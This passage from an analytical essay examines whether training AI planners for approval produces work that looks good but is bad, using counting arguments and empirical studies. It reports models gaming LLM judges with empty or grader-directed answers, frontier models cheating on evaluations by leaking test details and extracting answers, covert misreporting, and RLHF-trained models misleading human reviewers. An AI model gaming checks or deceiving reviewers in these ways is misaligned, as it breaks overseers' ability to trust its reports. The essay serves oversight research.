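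Part of the counting argument does survive. The share of sound proposals still falls exponentially as the number of choices grows, and a planner that does well with ten choices can do badly with fifty. The planner's error rate sets how fast it falls, though, and the size of the space has nothing to do with it. (The example treats errors as independent and assumes that a single one spoils the plan, which is harsh on plans that leave room for correction.)

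The example also helps with the central question in the original discussion, whether a better reviewer makes any difference if it is not nearly perfect. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 percent of unsound choices and rejects every proposal in which it catches one. If the planner draws evenly and there are fifty choices, about one approved proposal in 500,000 is sound. For that planner, the pessimist is roughly right that only a nearly perfect reviewer would help. But if the planner is right 95 percent of the time, the same reviewer raises the share of sound proposals from 8 percent of those submitted to 77 percent of those approved. It does this by rejecting nine proposals in ten, which takes only computing time.

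Training for approval can weaken a planner's preference for good plans. Suppose the unsound options save a little more money, so they look slightly better in the summary. If training multiplies the odds of an unsound choice by four, the chance of a sound choice falls from 95 to about 83 percent. The share of ten-choice proposals in which every choice is sound then falls from 60 to 15 percent. If the unsound options scored the same as the sound ones, that share would stay at 60 percent.

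One participant in the discussion concludes that the worry applies only to RL on people's judgments of research. He thinks a model that just imitates current alignment research would have the problem no worse than the field already does, and could still speed up the work a good deal.

Imitation faces its own objection, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two writers on AI risk. People want AI's help to make powerful AI safe because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model that learns from their attempts will repeat their bad ideas. In the water example, if all the engineers in the records get one of the ten choices wrong in the same way, a perfect imitator never writes a sound proposal. The 95 percent figure is plausible for pumps, because engineers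 find out whether their choices worked, but much less plausible for a problem that nobody has solved.

### The reply that people face the same count

Bad documents outnumber good ones whoever is writing, so one participant objects that the argument applies equally to people. It would imply that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, nearly all of the results will be persuasive but bad. He thinks this is partly true, but the writer's ability makes no difference to the argument, and he takes this as a sign that it leaves out what matters.

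*alignment mvp*, the essay that prompted the discussion, argues that if people can't judge alignment proposals even with AI help, good proposals from human researchers will stall too, because nobody will be able to tell that they deserve adopting. Another participant thinks people are instead too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cites the history of philosophy and of cryptography. He doesn't object to the counting argument for casting doubt on human work, because he thinks much of that work deserves it. Still, human engineers and scientists get things right far more often than one time in $10^{30}$, so a count of documents can't be a good guide to how often they fail.

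The defender of the argument replies that people don't have to rely on the finished text alone. Someone who writes a proposal knows how they arrived at it, and can trust the process as well as the result. If they explain their thinking well, an informed audience can check the process too. For a person, faking a whole train of thought is harder than faking a conclusion. But he expects that an AI system's thinking would probably be so unlike ours that it could fake reasoning people can follow more easily than it could actually think that way from the start. Another participant adds that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but that nobody is likely to have selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. Reviewers of a colleague's proposal rely on the colleague's good faith as well as their own judgment.

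These are good reasons to treat an AI system's proposal with more suspicion than a colleague's. But they are about where the proposal came from, so they concern the planner's preference for good plans and no longer depend on how many bad documents exist. Whether people can follow an AI system's reasoning depends on the system, and could differ between a model that learned to imitate honest researchers and one that training has pushed hard towards high scores.

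The participant who raised the objection suggests estimating the danger instead by imagining that the work is delegated to sociopathic people, or to people whose strengths differ slightly from ours. The water board might picture a consultant who is paid according to the score the board gives his plan and doesn't care what happens afterwards. He knows as much engineering as anyone and will propose the new pumps if that is the easiest way to get a score of nine. He will also drop the corrosion chemical if nobody is going to test the taps. How often he does each depends on his skill, what the summary covers, and how much the unsound options save, so counting the reports he could conceivably write would be a poor way to estimate it.

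### Which measure to count by

Another problem with counting is that "drawing evenly" can mean several things. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in probability. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equal-sided triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

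- If you pick the two endpoints evenly around the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a point evenly along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint evenly from the area inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method is even-handed about something different, and the question has no answer until somebody says how the chord is drawn.

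Plans have the same ambiguity. Suppose the pump plan needs a full page of specifications that allow no variation, while the corrosion plan needs none, so its page can hold any of a million harmless paragraphs. There are then a million bad documents for the one good document, but only one bad idea and one good idea. Some of the 100 missing bits could likewise come only from different wordings of the same bad proposals.

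A similar dispute concerns the goals of AI systems. Some researchers worry that future systems will *scheme*, meaning they will pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for expecting this, discussed in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that schemers could have many different goals, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so training seems likelier to produce a schemer.

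Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that it would also predict that neural networks overfit, doing well on their training examples but failing on new ones. Of the possible networks that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks generalise well in practice. Training evidently doesn't draw evenly from all the networks that fit.

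Even critics of the essay tend to accept this objection to the strict form of the argument, which treats every goal as equally likely. Some defend a "hazy" form, arguing only that many kinds of goal would lead to scheming, so people should take it seriously until they know why training would avoid it. Another reply is that overfitting was a real problem until researchers found techniques to prevent it, so people would have been right to expect it before then, and nobody has yet found equivalent techniques for scheming.

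In the discussion under *counting arguments in ai safety*, a commenter argues that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure that doesn't have specific information built into it. The essay's author replies that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably leads to legs.

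The commenter and the author disagree less than they seem to. The commenter starts with odds of 1 in $10^{9999}$ that a random superintelligent network is friendly, a number he made up for illustration, and arrives at about 50 percent after allowing for the effects of training. He says almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds. The author agrees that counts are some evidence, but thinks people should give them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

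In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments of this kind to a common argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, point out that only a tiny fraction of them function, and conclude that a random search could not find a working one. This conclusion doesn't count against evolution, because natural selection doesn't search at random.

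The comparison is less reassuring for plans than for proteins. Natural selection favours proteins that work, because one that only appeared to work would not help the organism. Researchers likewise check whether a network generalises by testing it on new examples whose answers they know. But a plan only has to look good to be approved. Evolution's success against enormous odds is therefore a reason to expect planners to become good at winning approval, but not a reason to expect the approved plans to be good.

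In another respect, the dispute over counting is easier to settle for plans than for goals. Training gives a system one set of goals, which nobody can observe directly, but a planner can write thousands of plans, and auditors can examine a sample of them closely. People who disagree about how to count all possible documents can therefore count the bad plans among those the planner actually produces.

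If good and bad plans score alike, selecting harder for plans that look good can't supply the missing bits of information, whatever measure is used. In that case, either the planner's training must make good plans common or the reviewer must learn something new about the plans. The counting argument doesn't show how often planners fail, because one planner can be right 60 percent of the time while another, facing the same million proposals, is almost never right.

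That has to be measured, which is much easier for some kinds of work than for others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He hopes that AI systems could do enough of it to help with conceptual research, which is harder to check. The proposals in the original discussion include a good deal of conceptual work. A low failure rate in programming or mathematics would be only indirect evidence about them, because a planner may have learned from far better examples in those fields.

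## How often high-scoring work turns out bad in present AI systems

Researchers have measured how often approved outputs are bad mostly in mathematics and programming, where they can check work far more thoroughly than the reviewer who scored it. The reported rates range from almost zero to more than half. Much of this variation comes from studies counting different things. For example, a model that cheats in 2 percent of all its attempts may have cheated in a quarter of its apparent successes.

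### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The *production rate* is the share of a planner's outputs that are bad but could pass review. The *false-positive rate* is the share of those outputs that the reviewer passes. The *bad share* is the proportion of all passed work that is bad. It depends on the other two rates and on how much good work the planner produces.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy programming tasks and 1,000 at hard ones. In each batch, it writes 20 programs that don't solve the task but fit the kind of test the grader runs, and 10 of these pass. All correct programs pass, and all other incorrect programs fail.

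| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 700 | 30 |
| Disguised failures | 20 | 20 |
| Disguised failures that pass | 10 | 10 |
| Production rate | 2% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| Bad share | 1.4% | 25% |

The model cheats equally often in both batches, and the tests catch it equally often. But the share of passing programs that are bad is 18 times higher on the hard tasks, because so few of the programs there are correct. A rate measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on hard tasks, even with the same model and reviewer.

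### Which flaws training finds

The production rate changes during RL, because training makes a planner repeat whatever earned a reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether measurements taken before training could predict which of a judge's flaws a planner would learn to exploit.

Lyu and colleagues used a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the planner and gave it mathematics problems to solve. The judge decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers knew from earlier work that such judges sometimes accept answers containing no mathematics. They studied 14 kinds of these answers, including stray symbols, bare claims to be correct, and text that imitates an instruction to the grader.

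A judge can have this weakness and still look reliable. The six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured were 93 to 99 percent accurate on the planner's ordinary answers. One of them scored about 98 percent, yet it accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60 percent of problems. Tests on ordinary answers don't reveal this flaw because those answers are almost never empty.

At each training step, the planner wrote 256 answers. For each kind of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated its *exposure*, the number of rewards it could expect to collect per step at the start of training:

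$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{production rate} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

In one run, the planner produced one kind of empty answer 2.1 percent of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61 percent of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. The planner produced another kind only 0.6 percent of the time, but the judge accepted it on 90 percent of problems, for an exposure of about 1.4. The planner exploited the first flaw, which had the higher exposure, even though the second had the higher false-positive rate.

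Before any special preparation, the planner hardly ever wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 categories. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step, or about eight in a run of 300 steps. Three control runs without preparation showed no exploitation.

Lyu and colleagues had to introduce exploitation through training before they could study it. They briefly trained the planner on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with various kinds of empty answer. Each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and all the kinds together made up about a quarter. The percentages were rotated across three versions of the planner, so that every kind was rare in one version and common in another. This let the researchers distinguish how often the planner wrote an empty answer from how readily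 a judge accepted it.

The study had 36 main training runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, two levels of difficulty and the three versions of the planner. Nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three were the controls. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, and the planner never received its verdicts. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

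The planner exploited flaws in 12 runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the production rate. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand, as expected if exploitation begins after a flaw has been rewarded a fairly constant number of times. That number ranged from 234 to 804. In the main runs, exploitation never began for a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. At the planner's natural rate of less than 0.03 rewards per step, reaching 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, assuming that rewards arriving so slowly have the same effect.

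Planting so many flaws at once is artificial, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with only two flaws each, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the single factors implied different results. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right.

Four other runs simulated a developer who patches a known flaw by adding a rule that rejects it. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the planner would exploit first in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw that the planner had originally exploited, other flaws were nearly as exposed, and the planner exploited one of them only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

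Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first flaw becomes common. In six runs, a second flaw became common later, and it always had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Once the planner regularly produces a flaw that the judge misses most of the time, switching to another flaw raises its score only if the judge misses that one even more often. A flaw's false-positive rate therefore matters more as training continues, provided that the planner still occasionally produces that flaw.

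Exposure is also the bad-plan side of the odds rule, counted per training step. Even a reviewer's worst blind spot does no harm as long as the planner never produces anything that falls into it.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues had the unprepared planner try each problem eight times. They classed the problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in difficulty, and in seven of them the run on hard problems had exploitation while the run on easy problems did not.

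The difference came from how the training method converts rewards into updates to the model, not from judges being more lenient on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7 percent of empty answers at both levels of difficulty.

The method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the planner write eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer pushes the planner towards repeating it with a strength, called the *advantage*, of

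$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, and about 0.5 when the judge accepts six of them. A lone success therefore changes the planner far more than one success among many, whether it is a real solution or an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepted. In the early steps of the runs with vulnerable judges, the judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones, so an accepted empty answer to a hard problem had about 2.6 times as much influence as one to an easy problem.

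GRPO also makes the planner less likely to repeat rejected answers, so an empty answer becomes more common on balance only if the judge accepts it more often than the planner's average answer. A trick that the judge accepts half the time will therefore spread if honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time, but not if it succeeds 64 percent of the time. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison to their score, it separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones even better than exposure alone, mainly because it explained why some highly exposed flaws never became widely exploited on easy problems.

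Scarce good work therefore raises the bad share in two ways. Among finished outputs, fewer good ones offset the bad, and during training, cheating has less honest success to compete with. This is a serious point for the pessimistic view, because people most want help with hard problems. One weakness in the evidence is that the hard and easy sets drew on two collections of problems in different proportions, and Lyu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with problems from a single collection.

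The study has other limits that affect how far its rates apply elsewhere. It used one small model for 300 steps, and the researchers supplied the flaws, which were crude. Anyone who read the answers would have rejected them at once, so the weak judge was approving plainly worthless work rather than work with hidden harms.

Newer judges seem less prone to these mistakes. One of the seven, a larger model released in 2026, regularly accepted only one kind of empty answer, but it accepted that kind on about 85 percent of problems. Another 2026 model accepted each kind on at most 1.5 percent of problems, and the researchers left it out because they expected no effect. But a more capable planner might find subtler flaws that the study's detectors weren't built to catch.

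### How often stronger models try to cheat

Frontier models cheat even when no one has deliberately made them do so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each test has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis broke the rules at least some of the time, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the exercise, or probing the testing software in case it leaked the answer.

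The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute tested five models and that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1 percent. This rate includes attempts that failed. An automated monitor counted the attempts, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

The share of bad work in AISI's published results is much lower and may be zero. Its staff read the transcripts before publishing a score, and as far as they know, they haven't missed any cheating, though they can't count cheating they failed to notice. A model can therefore cheat often without much bad work being approved, if somebody checks how it got its result.

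More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the rate of cheating depends a good deal on how developers train a model. The results in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* are consistent with this. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models acted covertly across 24 test environments. In one, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and Apollo checks whether it misreports them. The average rate of covert action was 5.12 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 2.46 percent for its successor GPT-5, but 28.36 percent for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5.

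Apollo's figures come closer than AISI's to measuring how often models produce hidden harms, because they count behaviour that the model kept from someone who should have known about it. They don't show how often an auditor would have believed a false report, and an average over test environments may not match the rate in ordinary work.

### Cheating among apparent successes

*Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, covers an assessment of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR checked runs that had been scored as successes and estimated that, on tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had cheated in at least 16 percent of them.

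The 16 percent figure is the share of apparently successful runs on long tasks that involved cheating, not the share of all attempts. If one run in ten appeared to succeed, for instance, successful cheating would make up only 1.6 percent of all runs. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. This fits Lyu and colleagues' result with their small model, although METR didn't vary difficulty while holding everything else fixed.

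In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. METR wanted to estimate Sol's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. It does this with more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

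| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

Taken at face value, the scores would mean that Sol could handle nearly seven weeks of full-time work at a stretch. METR's usual method suggests about a day and a half, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's ability.

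Cheating that is concentrated on the hardest tasks can distort a time-horizon estimate far more than its overall rate would suggest, because the longest tasks have a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out Sol's cheating, it had no data for several of those tasks, so the 24-fold difference in the time horizon doesn't mean that Sol cheated in most of its runs. METR says it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. It adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

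In one of METR's examples, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The automatic score was based on the results of such runs, not on how the model obtained them. Such behaviour makes a test less reliable as a measure of ability, because a copied answer may be correct without showing whether the model could have worked it out. In real work, the same behaviour might give a developer a program that passes its tests but fails elsewhere.

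METR was also limited as a checker, because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

A program can also pass its tests and still be bad without any cheating. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic scores with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each proposed fix by running tests on it. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 fixes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

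The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted and approved only 68 percent, which gave METR a measure of how strict or inconsistent they were. The share of AI fixes that maintainers would accept was only a third to a half of the share that passed the tests. After adjusting for how the maintainers had judged the human fixes, METR concluded that they would still reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed.

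That bad share is far higher than the 16 percent for cheating, but it covers a much wider range of faults. Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a fix:

- The code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions.
- It broke something else in the project.
- It didn't properly solve the problem.

A fix that breaks something else or leaves the original problem in place is more serious than clumsy code, because someone who relied on the tests would install it believing that it worked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejections were for such functional errors. The tests didn't detect these errors, but a maintainer who read the code could see them, and METR's results give no reason to think that the models were trying to disguise them.

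The models had one attempt at each problem and no chance to respond to criticism, which human contributors normally get. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. Better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current models.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests are also sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. Rejecting good work raises the share of bad outputs among those that pass. METR's maintainers looked at a small sample of fixes that had failed and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems, so strict tests were probably a smaller concern than lenient ones for the problems in this study.

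### Work that has no automatic test

Open-ended work such as strategy and research planning is harder to score, and there is less evidence about it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

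The reviewers rejected the designs as poor work, so this case doesn't support the fear that experts will readily approve bad proposals in fields without automatic tests. It is only weak evidence against that fear, because METR's staff were judging work in their own speciality, from models that may not have been trained to impress them. The philosophy result is more worrying for anyone who plans to use models to judge work in such fields, because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones is likely to approve more of the bad ones.

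These counts include only faults that somebody eventually found, so they are a poor guide to harms that also escape the second check. METR raised this problem in its report on Sol. It found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see, and thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up as well. METR may become more worried if future models cheat much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

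## Experiments that optimize approval and measure correctness separately

To test whether the search for approval causes faults, researchers train a planner on approval alone and compare its work from before and after training, since a count of faults in the finished work can't show what caused them. They score both sets of work against an answer key kept out of the training to see whether correctness rises along with approval.

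Approval can rise for more than one reason. If a share $c$ of the planner's answers is correct, then

$$\text{approval rate} = c \times (\text{share of correct answers approved}) + (1-c) \times (\text{false-positive rate}).$$

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the reviewer approves 70 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 55 percent, and 36 percent of the approved answers are wrong. Training then raises the approval rate to 60 percent. Someone who watched only the approval rate could not tell whether more answers were correct or the reviewer was approving more of the wrong ones. If correctness rose to two thirds, the share of approved answers that are wrong fell to 22 percent. If correctness stayed at one half and the reviewer began to approve half of the wrong answers, that share rose to 42 percent.

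The design also needs a control run in which the researchers reward correct answers directly. If correctness stays flat in that run too, the planner could not have learned the task in that set-up, and the researchers can conclude little about approval from its failure to improve when approval was the reward.

The measure of correctness must also be one that the planner can't learn to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained planners with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, then scored the results with a separate gold-standard judge. The planners scored well by learning to write adversarial outputs that exploit how such judges grade. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark graded by a model, so the scores alone would have suggested that the training had succeeded.

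### Human reviewers with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues used human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025). In their reading task, a model gets a question about a passage of around 4,000 words, chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and writes an argument for its choice. In their programming task, a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's tests, which average 34 per problem.

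For the reading task, the planner was trained with two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The other was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. For programming, the planner received a reward whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. Reviewers in a pilot study tested programs about as lightly, writing an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward also correlated with individual reviewers' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

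Human reviewers then judged the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program, and could write and run tests. No reviewer knew whether an output came from before or after training, and reviewers earned more for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. An output counted as approved if the reviewer was more than 50 percent confident in it.

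| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the reviewers ended up wrong more often than right. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only from questions that the planner got wrong both before and after training, so the rates rose because wrong answers became more convincing, not because the planner failed different questions.

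Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or included irrelevant quotations. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers resorted to running tests. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the reviewer's first test.

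The reviewers still made an effort when checking the trained planner's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Depending on the set-up, 71 to 90 percent of them made more errors on its work, so the result isn't due to a few gullible reviewers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than when they rewarded approval.

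They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the new planner, it did little better than chance. The detector may have failed because the planner had learned only what a convincing argument looks like and had no internal signal that the argument was false, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

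### The reward model that never saw the story

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran this experiment's code as a first step toward building on it. With the reading task and the general reward, reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained planners answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

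The reason is in the code. The reward model scored each argument without access to the story it was about. Wen and colleagues' own table of training data lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the options, the answer and the argument. The planner was given only the opening of the story, on average less than a tenth of it. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll asked GPT-4o, a larger model, whether these openings contained enough to settle the question, it judged that about 88 percent did not. Since the planner usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve little besides how convincing the arguments sounded.

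They then gave the whole story to both the planner and the reward model, which required a newer planner that could take in longer texts. They also had the planner reason before answering, and told the reward model to trust a quotation only if a checker had matched it to the story. Accuracy now rose from about 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it.

To see what the missing text had contributed, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the story explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the decline had already disappeared with the newer model or the new instructions, which they didn't test separately.

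Their correction covers one of the three set-ups, and they ran no study with people. At 72 percent accuracy, 28 percent of the answers are still wrong, and nobody knows whether these fool people more or less than wrong answers did before training. For programming, they found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the planner without these limits.

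The original team replied that the reward model's lack of information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check every claim against a long article, and a reward model without the article imitates that limit. They added that they had never prompted or rewarded deception of people as such, and that much training software shortens long texts.

The reply has some merit. Reviewers often approve things without seeing the relevant evidence, as the water board did, and arguments optimized against a reward model with no access to the story fooled even people who had it in front of them. But a planner with no way to determine the answer is severely handicapped, and the paper presented this set-up as standard. The utility's planner, by contrast, could at least propose the pumps. The result is good evidence of what happens when the reviewer lacks the facts and the planner has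 no honest way to score, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same effect.

### A judge that could solve the problems but didn't

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with a model as the judge and no missing text. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each school arithmetic word problem in the training set four times and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer in a rigid format without reasoning first.

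After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94 percent of answers to 1,319 new questions, up from 72 percent. The share of correct answers went from 21 to 20 percent. The judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training and about 91 percent after.

Training raised the bad share, the fraction of passed answers that were wrong, from about 72 percent to about 79 percent. This increase is smaller than the pass rates suggest because the judge was already poor. Before training, 28 percent of passed answers were right, compared with 21 percent of all answers. By the end, the two figures were almost the same, so a pass had lost most of the little value it had as evidence of correctness.

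When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not change. So the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate, but the planner had little room to improve its accuracy in that format.

The gap has a ceiling. A judge can only wrongly pass an answer that is wrong, so

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

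With reasoning allowed, the planner started at 76 to 88 percent accuracy, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Part of this evidence comes from a single training run, in which the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers after training. Only about 16 percent of the answers were wrong, so roughly one in ten accepted answers was wrong. The outcome was much better because the planner was usually right, even though the judge was still easy to fool.

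Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. A panel of three, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers in the run where it did best. Using the panel as the reward didn't help, since the planner learned to satisfy all three judges at once. With a different model as both planner and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five training runs.

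When the judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing did help, cutting that to 1.2 percent. The judge could solve 93 percent of these problems on its own, but it tended to go along with an answer it was shown. When Zhou trained a planner on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the planner's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The planner's accuracy stayed flat because a better judge didn't improve the planner's arithmetic.

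Zhou also tested selection without any training, which is closer to the water board's situation. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between that share and the share the judge passed grew from 20 to 59 points.

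Here, writing an answer first helped only judges that were good enough at the task. It cut the gap at 16 programs from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it slightly for the small model, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore of little use when the planner can do work that the reviewer can't.

### Better judges and worse ones

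In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small planners, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of arithmetic. The judges were separate models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that did not change during training. Each of the 12 planner-judge pairs had two to four training runs.

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy on 200 new problems hardly changed, and the largest average gain in any pair was 3.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. Under weak judges, however, accuracy fell, in the worst case from 33 to 2 percent, while the judge came to accept nearly everything.

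Rewarding correct answers raised the larger planner's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.6. That planner could therefore have become more accurate, but training on the judges' approval didn't make it so. The smaller planner gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under approval training isn't evidence against the judges. Without this control, the judges would have appeared to be at fault in both cases.

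Wang measured how badly each judge was fooled by how far its false-positive rate had moved towards 100 percent:

$$\text{fooled fraction} = \frac{\text{final rate} - \text{starting rate}}{1 - \text{starting rate}}.$$

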